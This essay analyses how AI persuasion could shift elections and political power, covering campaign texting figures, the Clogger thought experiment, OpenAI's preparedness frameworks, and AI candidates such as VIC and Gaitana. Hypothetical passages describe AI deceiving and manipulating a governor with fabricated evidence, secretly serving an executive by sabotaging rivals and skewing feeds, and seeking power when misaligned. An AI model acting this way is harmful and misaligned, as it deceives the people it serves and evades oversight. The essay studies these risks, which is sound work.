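Scale is a bigger obstacle for the chatbot than price. The invitation that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than one in 100, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would be expected to produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Even that may be too high, since people tend to respond better to a university than to other organisations. Recruiting every American user of Prolific would yield only about 5,500 votes.

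Text messages get more replies. KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that runs AI text conversations for campaigns. He says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. These are a vendor's own figures, and the people who reply may be those most interested in politics, whose votes are harder to change.

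Texting may also take away some of AI's advantage, because short messages may hold people's attention better on a phone but leave AI no more persuasive than skilled humans. Tom Carroll, the head of a rival firm called Convos, says long political texts are finished, and his company advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the length and speed of champion debaters, its lead over them disappeared.

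Some voters seek out chatbots for help with voting. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Others use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, or to check claims they have seen online. According to the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Pew's figures do not show how many want advice on voting.

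These conversations solve the problem of reaching voters, but no campaign controls them. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries that chatbots will mostly reinforce what people already think, leaving them more confident but no better informed. If so, the conversations would change few votes. A company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who secretly gained control of it, would be best placed to use these conversations for persuasion.

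### How much a campaign could gain

A simple calculation shows how these losses combine:

Change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a campaign's AI talks with 5% of voters and raises the campaign's share among them by 4 percentage points, and 40% of that gain lasts until election day. The campaign's overall share then rises by 0.05 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.08 percentage points, or 800 votes per million voters.

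The inputs are illustrative, but the last two are close to measured values. In the *Nature* study, each candidate's share rose by 1 to 2 points after a conversation in the US and by 5 to 7 points in Canada. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 38% of the effect remained after five weeks. The figure of 5% of voters reached is more of a guess, and an optimistic one given the response rates for texts and advertisements.

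Now suppose the campaign is losing 49% to 51%. Each voter who switches narrows the gap by two votes, so only 1% of all voters need to switch to close it. The campaign would still have to reach 1 ÷ (4 × 0.4) = 62.5% of the electorate. The next table varies the effect and how long it lasts.

| Effect on vote choice (pp) | Share that lasts | Gain from reaching 5% (pp) | Share to reach to close a 2-point gap |
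|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.04 | Impossible (125%) |
| 4 | 15% | 0.03 | Impossible (167%) |
| 4 | 40% | 0.08 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 10% |

The 15% row is similar to what Hackenburg and colleagues found five to ten months after the debates about policy. The 100% rows are for conversations held just before the vote. This gives a campaign a reason to wait until then, but it would have to hold a huge number of conversations in a few days, which software is far better suited to do than volunteers.

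Repeated conversations might also keep the effect from fading. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers studying partisan media have generally assumed that effects build up with repeated exposure, and that this assumption still needs testing.

The gain from texting is smaller still. If a campaign texted every voter and 1% had a proper conversation, an effect of the same size and durability would yield 0.016 points, or 160 votes in a million. That could decide a very close race, and a campaign can concentrate its texts where races are close, but it would rarely change who governs a country.

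Much more persuasive AI would win more votes, but persuasiveness alone can't make up for very low reach. If conversations changed the votes of 30% of the people reached and the effect didn't fade, a campaign that reached 1% of voters would gain 0.3 points. An AI would also have to be good at getting people to start talking to it, and none of the persuasion experiments measured that skill.

### Turnout

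A campaign can also gain votes by getting more of its existing supporters to the polls. Each extra supporter who votes adds one vote to the margin, while each voter who switches from the opponent adds two. To close a 20,000-vote gap, a campaign needs 10,000 voters to switch or 20,000 more supporters to turn out.

Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the US, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris AI. Harris supporters ended up 2.1 points higher if they talked with the pro-Harris AI instead of the pro-Trump one. The median answer was already 100 at the start, so most people had little room to move up. Among those who started below 100, the gap was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

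The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. In Canada, neither AI clearly made its own side more likely to vote. In Poland, the AI with the standard instructions raised the likelihood of voting by 4.4 points among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters but did not raise it among Karol Nawrocki's.

These are all statements of intent. People who say they will vote sometimes don't, and in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, changes in opinion poorly predicted what people did.

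### Clogger and its rivals

The calculation so far assumes that only one side has an AI. Clogger, the imaginary machine that works for a presidential campaign, comes from an argument about what happens when both sides can have one. The political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig invented it. Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, a version of their essay, describes three ways in which it would go beyond the targeted advertising that campaigns use now:

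- It would write different messages for each voter, perhaps with images and video.
- It would learn by trial and error which messages change votes, a method called reinforcement learning.
- It would carry on a conversation with each voter throughout the campaign and adapt to the replies.

Clogger's only objective would be to win votes, so its messages would not have to be true or even political. It might send an opponent's supporters news about their favourite sport to bury the political messages they receive. It might also manipulate people's online groups to make it seem that their friends and neighbours support its candidate.

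Fung and Lessig doubt that campaigns would agree to give up such machines, since consultants might see using them as part of their duty to their clients. In a contest between Clogger and its rival Dogger, voting and counting would proceed as usual, but Fung and Lessig think the result would no longer be democratic, because people would have voted for reasons that had little to do with the candidates' policies. A president who won this way might carry out the party's programme anyway, or keep doing whatever the machine predicted would secure re-election.

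The argument relies mostly on its weakest claim, that Clogger would learn to change votes. Reinforcement learning needs feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and find out each time whether it won, but ballots are secret and the election happens once. Clogger would have to learn from substitutes, such as whether people reply or what they say they will do. It might become very good at getting friendly replies without winning many votes.

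Personal tailoring also seems to add less than Fung and Lessig expected. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the individual nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But that research used older models, and nobody has tested an AI that follows the same voter for months.

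Another reply is that rival campaigns' AIs would cancel out, but they would do so fully only if their gains were equal. In the earlier example, a campaign gained 0.08 points by reaching 5% of voters. If its rival reached just as many voters with an equally persuasive AI, the result would not change. If the rival reached only half as many, the first campaign would keep a net gain of 0.04 points. A campaign with a less persuasive AI could also gain more by reaching more people, since reaching 10% of voters with an effect of 4 points would gain more than reaching 5% with an effect of 6.

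Even if the two sides' machines cancelled each other out, Fung and Lessig's worry about why people vote as they do would remain. Cancelling out also depends on both sides having similar machines. Access to AI models alone is unlikely to create a lasting gap, since cheap training can make a freely available model almost as persuasive as the leading ones. Voter data, money and speed of adoption might matter more. According to the experts KIOS consulted, Republicans have been adapting to AI faster than Democrats. The gap could be wider if a company kept its best model for one side or ran a chatbot that millions of voters already consult.

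Fung and Lessig suggest stronger privacy laws, to keep the machine from getting the data it needs, and rules that make campaigns disclose when a bot wrote a message. Privacy laws might help less than they hoped if tailoring messages adds little to their persuasiveness. Disclosure would inform voters, but it might not make them harder to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, a chatbot that called itself an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

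### AI in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

Nothing like Clogger decided the 2024 elections. Campaigns mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims to have cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third. In 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, became the first to use an AI that could hold conversations in automated phone calls. After Congressman Don Beyer declined to debate two long-shot challengers, they debated an AI avatar of him.

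Some of these uses were publicity stunts meant to attract news coverage, which they could do even if voters did not find the AI persuasive. An assessment published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found that AI made little difference to the elections of 2023 and 2024. This counts against the predictions made about those years, but it is weaker evidence about later elections because few campaigns had yet tried persuasive conversations with AI on large numbers of voters.

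More campaigns tried using AI to talk with voters in the midterm elections of November 2026. Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had reached about half that target. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, roughly one for every 80 to 125 texts. A person usually wrote the first message, and the AI took over when the voter replied.

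CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published four days before the vote, describes the bots as language models that campaigns load with approved material. The bots answer questions and record what voters care about, but only some try to change people's minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". He said he wanted voters to feel heard, and called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

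Others in political texting told KIOS that campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company that relies on people, had ethical concerns about letting AI write to voters, though he was happy for it to analyse data or guide volunteers.

The firms' figures show that campaigns can hold tens of thousands of AI conversations, but not how people voted afterwards or how the same people would have voted without the texts. To measure an effect on votes, a campaign would need a control group.

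### Why it is hard to credit AI with a win

Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, beat Joe Biden in the 2024 primary in American Samoa after campaigning extensively with AI avatars. The avatars may have helped, but so may other parts of his campaign, news coverage or local opinion of Biden. We can't rerun the vote without the avatars to see whether he would still have won.

Comparing many campaigns doesn't solve the problem, because the ones that use AI differ from the rest. The American Prospect expects AI to help most where challengers take on incumbents in safe seats. Most of those challengers lose, so AI could look useless even if it won them votes. AI could also look far more effective than it is if Republicans use it more and have a good year for other reasons.

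Conversations create a similar bias. Someone who texts with a candidate's bot for an hour was probably already interested in the candidate. If these people vote for the candidate more often than people who ignored its texts, the bot may have caused none of the difference.

Random assignment deals with these problems, but detecting small effects requires very large experiments. The campaign that gains 0.08 points by reaching 5% of voters would need to compare about 6 million voters it tried to reach with another 6 million it left alone to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain in a close race. Data on how people voted in the past would reduce those numbers, but they would probably still exceed the size of most electorates.

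A more practical design would randomize only the voters who reply, since the AI takes over only then. The campaign could randomly assign each of them to the AI or to a polite message with no persuasion. Among people who talk with the AI, the lasting effect in this example is 1.6 points, and detecting it would take about 15,000 people in each group. Vector Political had already held almost that many conversations by July. The campaign would still have to ask people how they voted, and many would not answer.

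Even a well-run experiment would measure only how one campaign's conversations affected the people who had them. It would miss votes that changed because a rival bought its own AI or because reporters wrote about the bots. The results may also go unpublished, since a campaign has little reason to share a success that its opponents could copy, and a failure could hurt sales for the firms that sell AI texting.

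## Whether stronger persuasion could bring political power

A campaign that gains 800 votes per million from AI conversations might win a close race, but it would not dominate a country. Writers who expect persuasion to bring AI systems political power assume either that AI will become far more persuasive than it is today, or that it will gain power by persuading a few influential people instead of millions of voters.

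### Three strengths of superhuman persuasion

Writers use "superhuman" for very different abilities:

- A modest edge, where AI is somewhat more persuasive than the best humans in the same kind of conversation.
- A large edge across many contacts, where no single conversation is extraordinary, but AI talks with millions of people, remembers them and coordinates what it tells them.
- Near-total persuasion, where AI can make almost anyone believe or do almost anything.

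In typed debates, AI already has a modest advantage over champion debaters, but only when it can write more and faster than they do. No experiment has shown either of the other two strengths.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) drew similar distinctions, rating models by the quality of human persuasion they could supply at almost no cost. A Medium model could match a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model, the only level OpenAI called superhuman, could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, or keep developing one that still rated Critical. OpenAI described the thresholds as speculative.

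Today's AI seems to fall between Medium and High. Champion debaters are much more persuasive than typical people, but someone who changes a country also has followers, a reputation and an organisation. Nobody has compared AI with such a person. OpenAI has stopped using the scale and, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), dropped its specific evaluations of persuasion after recent models had reached Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that society could not cope with a Critical model.

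OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has since brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", a risk that includes election interference. The framework sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring released models may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring could catch a customer who runs an influence campaign, but it would give little warning that a new model was much more persuasive than the last, and it is a weak check on the people who run the company.

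### Why a modest edge might be enough

People have taken over countries without superhuman abilities. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. By this argument, an AI slightly better than a talented human could do the same, especially if it backed many ambitious people at once and dropped those who failed.

Backing many people who seek power is less likely to work than a simple calculation suggests. If an AI backs 20 people and each has an independent 5% chance of gaining power, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the attempts are linked, because if one of the 20 reveals the AI's help to a journalist, the other 19 are in trouble too. They may also be competing for the same office, and their rivals would have AI advisers of their own.

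Luck is less of an obstacle than it seems. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis, perhaps mass unemployment caused by AI. The plan also doesn't require much public trust, because the AI needs only a few people who find its help useful. But it has to direct them for years without anyone stopping it. So besides a modest edge in conversation, the plan requires secrecy and long-range planning, which are closer to the second strength.

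Some evidence suggests that AI can handle this kind of politics on a small scale. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make deals in private and often break them. Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. An earlier Meta system, which had learned a version without conversation only by playing against itself, did very badly against programs trained on human play. Political skill may likewise require a lot of practice with real people. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a politician who breaks a promise may have to work with the same people for another 20 years.

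### Small gains that add up

Persuasion could also change politics without any AI seeking power. Parties, churches and activist movements could use AI to find sympathetic people, refine their messages and coach volunteers before difficult conversations. Small improvements might matter a lot because ideas spread from person to person. If a tool helps each person pass an idea on to 10% more people, after 20 steps the idea will be reaching 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as many people as it otherwise would. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a movement runs out of people to convert and its opponents respond.

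This version requires only a modest advantage in persuasion, and people direct the tools. It also begins with people trusting the tools, because many would use them on themselves to become more committed to what they already believe. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but their members would become harder for others to persuade. Compromise would then be more difficult, even with no AI in office. If one movement had much better tools than the rest, it could grow by drawing people away from them and use its size to collect more money and data.

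Burtell and Woodside worry more that everyone will come to believe the same things, and they give a commercial reason why nobody might stop this. A company loses customers when its AI makes obvious mistakes, but it is less likely to lose them over plausible falsehoods they never discover. It might even profit if its AI encouraged beliefs that made people more predictable or better customers.

Burtell and Woodside set their standard at AI being more persuasive than 99% of humans, but the loss of control they describe depends just as much on the number of contacts between AI and people. It also depends on how similar the AI systems are. If ten companies' chatbots push in ten directions, nobody controls public opinion. But if the chatbots have learned from much the same text and share a leaning, they could move people in one direction without coordination. The experiment in which GPT-4o shifted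 views on feminism without being told to take a side shows how this could start.

### Persuasion by trusted advisers

An AI might gain more influence by advising a few officials than by arguing with the public. In one hypothetical case, a governor ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The governor listens to the AI's next warning. Some months later, the AI warns that a longtime adviser is working against the governor. A think-tank report and many emails from voters seem to confirm this, but the AI helped produce both. When the governor asks the AI to make the case for the adviser, it gives a weak argument.

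The AI in this story relies on its record and on its control over what the governor sees, so it doesn't need extraordinary rhetoric. In any one conversation, it may be no more persuasive than a good human adviser. It can also be honest nearly all the time, because it only has to mislead the governor on a few important decisions.

People can come to trust a chatbot even when nobody intends it. According to Burtell and Woodside, Google asked Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, in 2022 to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine instead became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and went public after the company rejected his claim. Burtell and Woodside also describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that gained 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. By its makers' count, the average session with Xiaoice lasted 23 exchanges, compared with nine in a text conversation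 between people. These cases show that people can form strong beliefs about a chatbot or spend a lot of time with one, but they don't show that officials would make political decisions based on what it tells them.

Human experts exaggerate the dangers in their own field and have political biases, yet democracies survive them. This is partly because each expert reaches few decision-makers, and partly because politicians can usually follow the argument well enough to ask someone else. Both protections weaken if the same AI advises half the government and also summarises the objections to its own advice.

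A second AI from a rival company could help. It would need information that didn't pass through the first one, and a reason to expose the first one's errors rather than go along with them. The governor would also have to make time to consult it. Officials who check everything might fall behind colleagues who just follow good advice, so they would face pressure to stop checking.

Some critics say the danger is that people will defer to AI because it is competent, and that "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. It is reasonable to follow advice that is usually better than your own judgement, even when you can't understand the reasoning behind it. Sam Altman's scenario in The Washington Times, where leaders rely on AI without any plotting, fits this view.

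A warning about manipulative chatbots would do little for the governor, who has good reasons to listen to the AI. The governor would benefit more from keeping human experts who gather their own information and from recording how often the AI's advice turns out to be right. But a record is useful only for questions of the same kind. An AI can give good advice on bridges and budgets, where mistakes soon show up, and then advise on whether an adviser is loyal or whether AI systems deserve rights, where no quick result shows if the advice was good.

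### Whether political talent has a ceiling

Sceptics doubt that anyone, human or AI, can be vastly better than others at politics. Chess champions beat strong opponents again and again, but famous politicians mostly rise to power only once or twice, in one country, so it is hard to tell whether they succeeded through talent or by being the right person at the right time. Even the best political forecasters beat others only over fairly short periods, so however clever an AI was, it might not be able to plan a rise to power years ahead.

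The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because we would see few repeat successes even if talent mattered a great deal. Someone who takes power and keeps it has no need to take it again elsewhere. Lyndon Johnson's career in the US Senate suggests that some people are unusually good at politics. The sceptics say that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, success in sales comes mostly from finding the right customers and making many attempts. That may favour AI, since software can do both cheaply.

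Bocconi University reports some evidence of a limit to how persuasive short texts can be. Once a model could write a readable, relevant 200-word argument, making the model larger added little. But the fixed length kept AI from using more words, an advantage it later had over the debaters. The finding also doesn't show that months of advice would have a similar limit.

Another reason for doubt is that evolution has long selected humans for skill at persuasion. It would also have favoured people who could tell when someone was trying to exploit them, so the argument depends partly on listeners' ability to resist persuasion. It is most convincing for face-to-face persuasion among people who know each other. Humans didn't evolve to type long replies in under a second, so it isn't surprising that AI surpassed them there first.

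### People who don't want to be persuaded

People can resist persuasion, which is a more serious problem for the prediction that it could become near-total. Hypnosis works mostly on people willing to go along with it, and someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it. In the contests with debaters, AI shifted the opinions of people who disagreed with it, but they had agreed to take part and had no stake in keeping those opinions.

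*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes an informal test in which the target did have a reason to resist. Its author, who writes the newsletter of Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened a market on whether users could persuade him to resolve it "yes". He promised to try hard to resolve it "no", and thought he had about an 80% chance of succeeding. Over the following month, a couple of hundred people traded on the result. They offered cat pictures, threatened bad ratings and pledged money to charity. One man sent long messages every day, then met him in person and turned out to be pleasant. The author gave in after about $4,000 in donations and an appeal involving that man's bet with his son.

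The post's main conclusion is that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. This would limit an AI that ran an open campaign, since its success would alert its opponents. But a reader of the post pointed out that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who joins in makes the next more likely to join. Pushback also requires opponents who notice what is happening, and the governor's adviser might not. The test is weak evidence because it involved only one man, who set his own price, and it didn't compare humans with an AI.

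It is more useful for showing how definitions of superhuman persuasion differ. The author thinks the term should mean something like getting people to do what they have firmly decided not to do, and doesn't think bribes below the going rate should count. Others also count bribery, blackmail and deception. On the broader definition, an AI with money and private information might become superhuman fairly soon. But anyone with the same money could make the same offer, so the AI's success would reflect who had funded it as much as how persuasive it was.

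Believers in near-total persuasion also point to people who have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, sometimes seriously harming them. These cases show that some people are very vulnerable, but not that an AI can choose what a person comes to believe or that it could have the same effect on most people. None of the arguments about ambitious allies, political movements or advisers depends on persuasion this strong.

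### A human leader raised by AI

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario that combines several of these routes. The head of the leading AI company has secretly made its AI loyal to him. The AI writes his speeches, tells him what to post and advises him on his appearance. Other ambitious people have come to depend on it for the same help, but it gives him better help and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes their code, so it can show people slightly more good news about him and slightly less bad news.

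He never stands for election. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He then replaces the other advisers one by one until he makes the real decisions and the president only announces them. The public finds out gradually, at a pace the AI has chosen to avoid an outcry.

In the forum discussion of the scenario, one commenter doubted that such subtle help could multiply the executive's odds of success by more than ten. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over to about 1%, and a 10% chance to about 53%. The commenter thought an executive's chance without AI help was very small. The commenter also thought that TikTok, with similar control over what people saw, could not have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese government in power a few years earlier, because the losing side would have noticed.

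The disagreement was mostly about how strong the AI was. When others pointed out that the scenario's AI is "wildly superhuman" at politics, the commenter put the chance of success above 50%. Another commenter thought the AI would not need to be that good, because millions of copies with the skill of a top human could together achieve the same result. Kastner tentatively agrees that such skill might be enough if the AI also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all, which is the second strength, a large edge across many contacts. Kastner adds that the executive has to start with power and prestige, so the scenario is weak evidence of what AI could do for an unknown candidate.

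A harder objection to answer is that plenty of research covers nudging large groups, but much less shows that an AI can get particular people to do particular things. The scenario needs both, because a candidate has to win the election and then, as president, accept the executive's choice of advisers. The petition and donation experiments did get individuals to act, but signing a petition or donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than giving up control of a government.

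Competing AIs play little part because the scenario assumes that the company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals and that the government then gives it their computing power. The rivals' AIs are allowed to inspect the company's AI but are too weak to find anything. If several companies stayed close in capability, each could expose the others and would have a strong reason to do so. Kastner's team accepts that this would make a takeover harder. Their guesses at the chance that the head of an AI company becomes a dictator with AI's help, in this way or another, range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over.

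### Winning with AI and AI winning for itself

Better methods for making AI do what its developers want would reduce the risk of an AI gaining power for itself, since only a misaligned AI would do that. But they could increase the risk of a person, such as an ambitious executive, using AI to gain power, because that person needs an AI that reliably obeys.

Kastner's scenario suggests that a government could prevent secret loyalty to an executive much more easily than misalignment. It could require AI companies to be open about their work, monitor all staff, including the boss, and hold AI systems used inside the company to the same rules as those sold to the public. If the executive broke the law, a court could try him. These measures would do less about a misaligned AI, because removing its human ally would leave its goals unchanged and it could look for another ally.

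Voters might not be able to tell whether a successful leader with excellent advice was using the AI or being used by it. He might not know either, since the scenario assumes that nobody can reliably check an AI's goals. An executive who trusted his AI to be loyal would be risking his own future, which might put some people off trying.

One case could also turn into the other without the AI betraying anyone. A leader might begin by deciding what he wants and asking the AI how to get it. After a few years of good results, he might let it choose his staff and then his policies, and eventually he might sign whatever it gives him.

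## AI candidates and officials so far

Some candidates have promised voters that they would hold office while an AI makes the decisions, though a leader could also hand decisions to an AI gradually without ever telling voters. Since 2018, at least eight AI candidates or AI-led parties have sought votes or announced that they would. None won a seat, and four never reached a ballot.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What the AI would have decided | Legal candidate | Votes |
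|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa, Russian president, 2018 | Online supporters of a voice assistant | The president's decisions | None | Not on the ballot |
| Michihito Matsuda, mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Matsuda | City policy | Matsuda | 4,013 (about 9%) |
| SAM, New Zealand parliament, planned for 2020 | Nick Gerritsen, an entrepreneur | Policy positions, based on chats with voters | None | Never stood |
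| Synthetic Party, Danish parliament, 2022 | An artist collective, Computer Lars | The party's platform | None (people would have stood for it) | Not on the ballot |
| Yas Gaspadar, Belarusian parliament, 2024 | The opposition in exile | Nothing, as it was a protest | None | Not on the ballot |
| AI Steve, UK parliament (Brighton Pavilion), 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman | How to vote, based on talks with constituents | Endacott | 179 (0.3%) |
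| VIC, mayor of Cheyenne, US, 2024 | Victor Miller, a library employee | Everything the mayor decides | Miller | 327 of 11,036 (3.0%) |
| Gaitana IA, Colombian Congress, 2026 | A team from the Zenú Indigenous community | Nothing alone; it would summarise bills for users to vote on | Carlos Redondo (Senate) and Luz Rincón (House) | Under 3,000 (under 2%) |

Matsuda's result, the best in the table, came more than four years before ChatGPT's release. But Matsuda had only two opponents, so voters who disliked the established candidates had few other options.

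Reports often confuse the AI with its human stand-in. A TRT World opinion piece called Matsuda a machine, but he was a man who promised to let AI guide the city's policy. The piece also said Alisa received a couple of thousand votes for president. All eight candidates on the Russian ballot were people, so any votes for Alisa must have come from its online campaign.

Some of these campaigns were not serious attempts to govern. The Synthetic Party was partly an art project, with a platform generated from the writings of small Danish parties. It fell far short of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed. Yas Gaspadar was a chatbot that the Belarusian opposition promoted as a candidate the government couldn't arrest. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* lists it beside VIC and AI Steve.

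Endacott had a commercial interest as well as a political one, because he headed Neural Voice, the company that made AI Steve. Voters could talk to the AI online and suggest policies, and it would summarise the conversations. According to Popular Science, it could reportedly hold 10,000 conversations at once. Endacott said he would vote in parliament as the AI's policies required, even when he disagreed. AI Steve won 179 votes.

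### VIC's campaign for mayor

Miller decided to run after a dispute over public records. The city attorney of Cheyenne, Wyoming, told him he could not request records anonymously. The state ombudsman agreed with Miller that no law prevented it. The city gave him the records but called this an exception. Miller believed that an AI would know the law better than the officials did (Wolfson, 2024, *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*).

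Miller built VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, with OpenAI's technology and called himself its "meat avatar". He planned to give VIC the documents for each decision, sometimes hundreds of pages, along with emails from residents. VIC would decide, and Miller would sign the paperwork and attend the ceremonies. He also planned to point a camera at his laptop to prove that he was keeping his promise.

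A camera would have shown Miller copying VIC's answers, but he could still have influenced them because he would have chosen what VIC read and how to phrase each question. He had also written its instructions, which were to have a sense of humour, be sceptical of lofty proposals and never change its votes. A stand-in can therefore keep the promise to follow an AI and still get much of what he wants.

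VIC and Miller also gave conflicting accounts of who would govern. VIC told Wolfson that human collaborators, led by Miller, would always be part of its decisions. Miller said VIC was "humble bragging" and would do all the work itself. A voter who relied on VIC's account would have misunderstood what Miller was offering.

Mayor Patrick Collins argued that the job needed human judgement. He gave the example of a parking garage that people thought was unsafe at night. The data didn't support them, but the city was installing emergency call boxes anyway so that they would feel safe. This is a weak argument against VIC, since Miller could have told it about the residents' fears. Collins's own record is a stronger argument, since he said he had calmed the infighting in city government by dealing with people in person.

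The city's list of candidates at first showed VIC's name. In June 2024, Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person could run, and the city replaced VIC's name with Miller's. The county clerk later issued a statement correcting news reports that an AI was on the ballot.

The same month, OpenAI shut down the tools behind two AI candidates, including VIC, according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024). OpenAI said Miller had broken its terms of use, which prohibited political campaigning. Miller threatened to switch to Llama 3, a Meta model that people can download and run themselves. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reported that he instead rebuilt VIC on OpenAI's service and said the new version worked just as well.

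Reports differ on whether OpenAI cut off Miller's own access. StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor* reports that OpenAI first closed public access to VIC and eventually shut Miller out too. Fox News reports that Miller could still use the technology, though he called losing the account a major setback. After the election, he told Thier that VIC 2.0 was still running and that OpenAI had not found it.

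OpenAI could disrupt the campaign but apparently couldn't end it. The company had acted against a candidate under its own rules, without a decision by a court or an election official. If VIC had won, OpenAI could have cut it off in the middle of the term. OpenAI could also have unintentionally changed how the city was governed by updating the model, and by the following spring the mayor might have been noticeably different from the one voters chose in August.

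Using a downloaded model would protect a candidate from being cut off by the model's provider. But if Miller had moved VIC to Llama 3, a different model would have made the decisions under the same name. A promise to follow an AI leaves open which model that is, who may replace it, and whether voters should have a say in the replacement.

The vote in August 2024 was a nonpartisan primary. Collins won 6,286 votes, or 57%, and advanced to the November election along with the runner-up. Miller came fourth with 327 votes. David Karpf, a media researcher at George Washington University, had told CNN that nobody would vote for a chatbot to run a city. Miller said he had only a handful of family and friends, so most of his voters must have been strangers.

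In his concession statement, which he said VIC had mostly written, Miller announced a group called the Rational Governance Alliance. It would develop ways for AI to make all the decisions in public office, with people as the "legal and physical intermediaries". He called himself the first "rationally bound delegate".

### Gaitana and rule by consensus

Gaitana IA, named after an Indigenous leader who fought the Spanish in the 16th century, ran for Colombia's Congress in March 2026. It appeared online as a blue-skinned woman with a robotic voice, but its founders reject the idea that an AI was going to Congress. One of them, Natalia Aase, told The Bogotá Post that people led the project and that Gaitana was a tool for reaching consensus.

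The idea came from how the Zenú, an Indigenous people of Colombia's Caribbean coast, make decisions. Men, women and young people gather around tables to discuss subjects such as fishing or women's health. Carlos Redondo, the engineer who started the project, says a Zenú leader is an elder who goes from house to house looking for agreement. His team wanted to do the same online.

In LiFO's *Ψηφίζοντας αλγόριθμο στην Κολομβία* (2026), Redondo said Gaitana would reduce a 200-page bill, for example, to five infographics and send them to more than 10,000 users. They would give their opinions, and the position backed by half of them plus one would become the representative's vote. Users could also propose subjects for debate and turn agreed proposals into bills.

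Aase said that, unlike ChatGPT, the AI arranged information from users instead of generating its own. The platform recorded decisions on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Webtekno's *Kolombiya'da Seçimlere "Yapay Zekâ Adayı" Damga Vurdu* adds that a 15-person ethics committee would check that the representatives followed the users' decisions. VIC had no equivalent of the users or the committee.

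Summarising still gives an AI some power. Five infographics leave out most of a 200-page bill, and people might vote differently if the summary included only the cost or only the benefits. A record of the votes would not reveal a slanted summary. Users would need to check the summary against the full bill, which Gaitana was meant to save them from reading.

The founders thought their system would be hard to manipulate. Aase said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and that nobody could manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they were. Redondo said that sabotage would take about 6,000 users. That figure would be right if nearly everyone voted, but if only 500 people voted on a minor bill, 251 could decide it. Anonymity makes bribery harder, but it offers less protection against a persuasive chatbot that can talk to every user.

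Critics also pointed out that many people in rural and Indigenous areas have poor internet access. A system that follows its users could easily neglect the people it was meant to represent.

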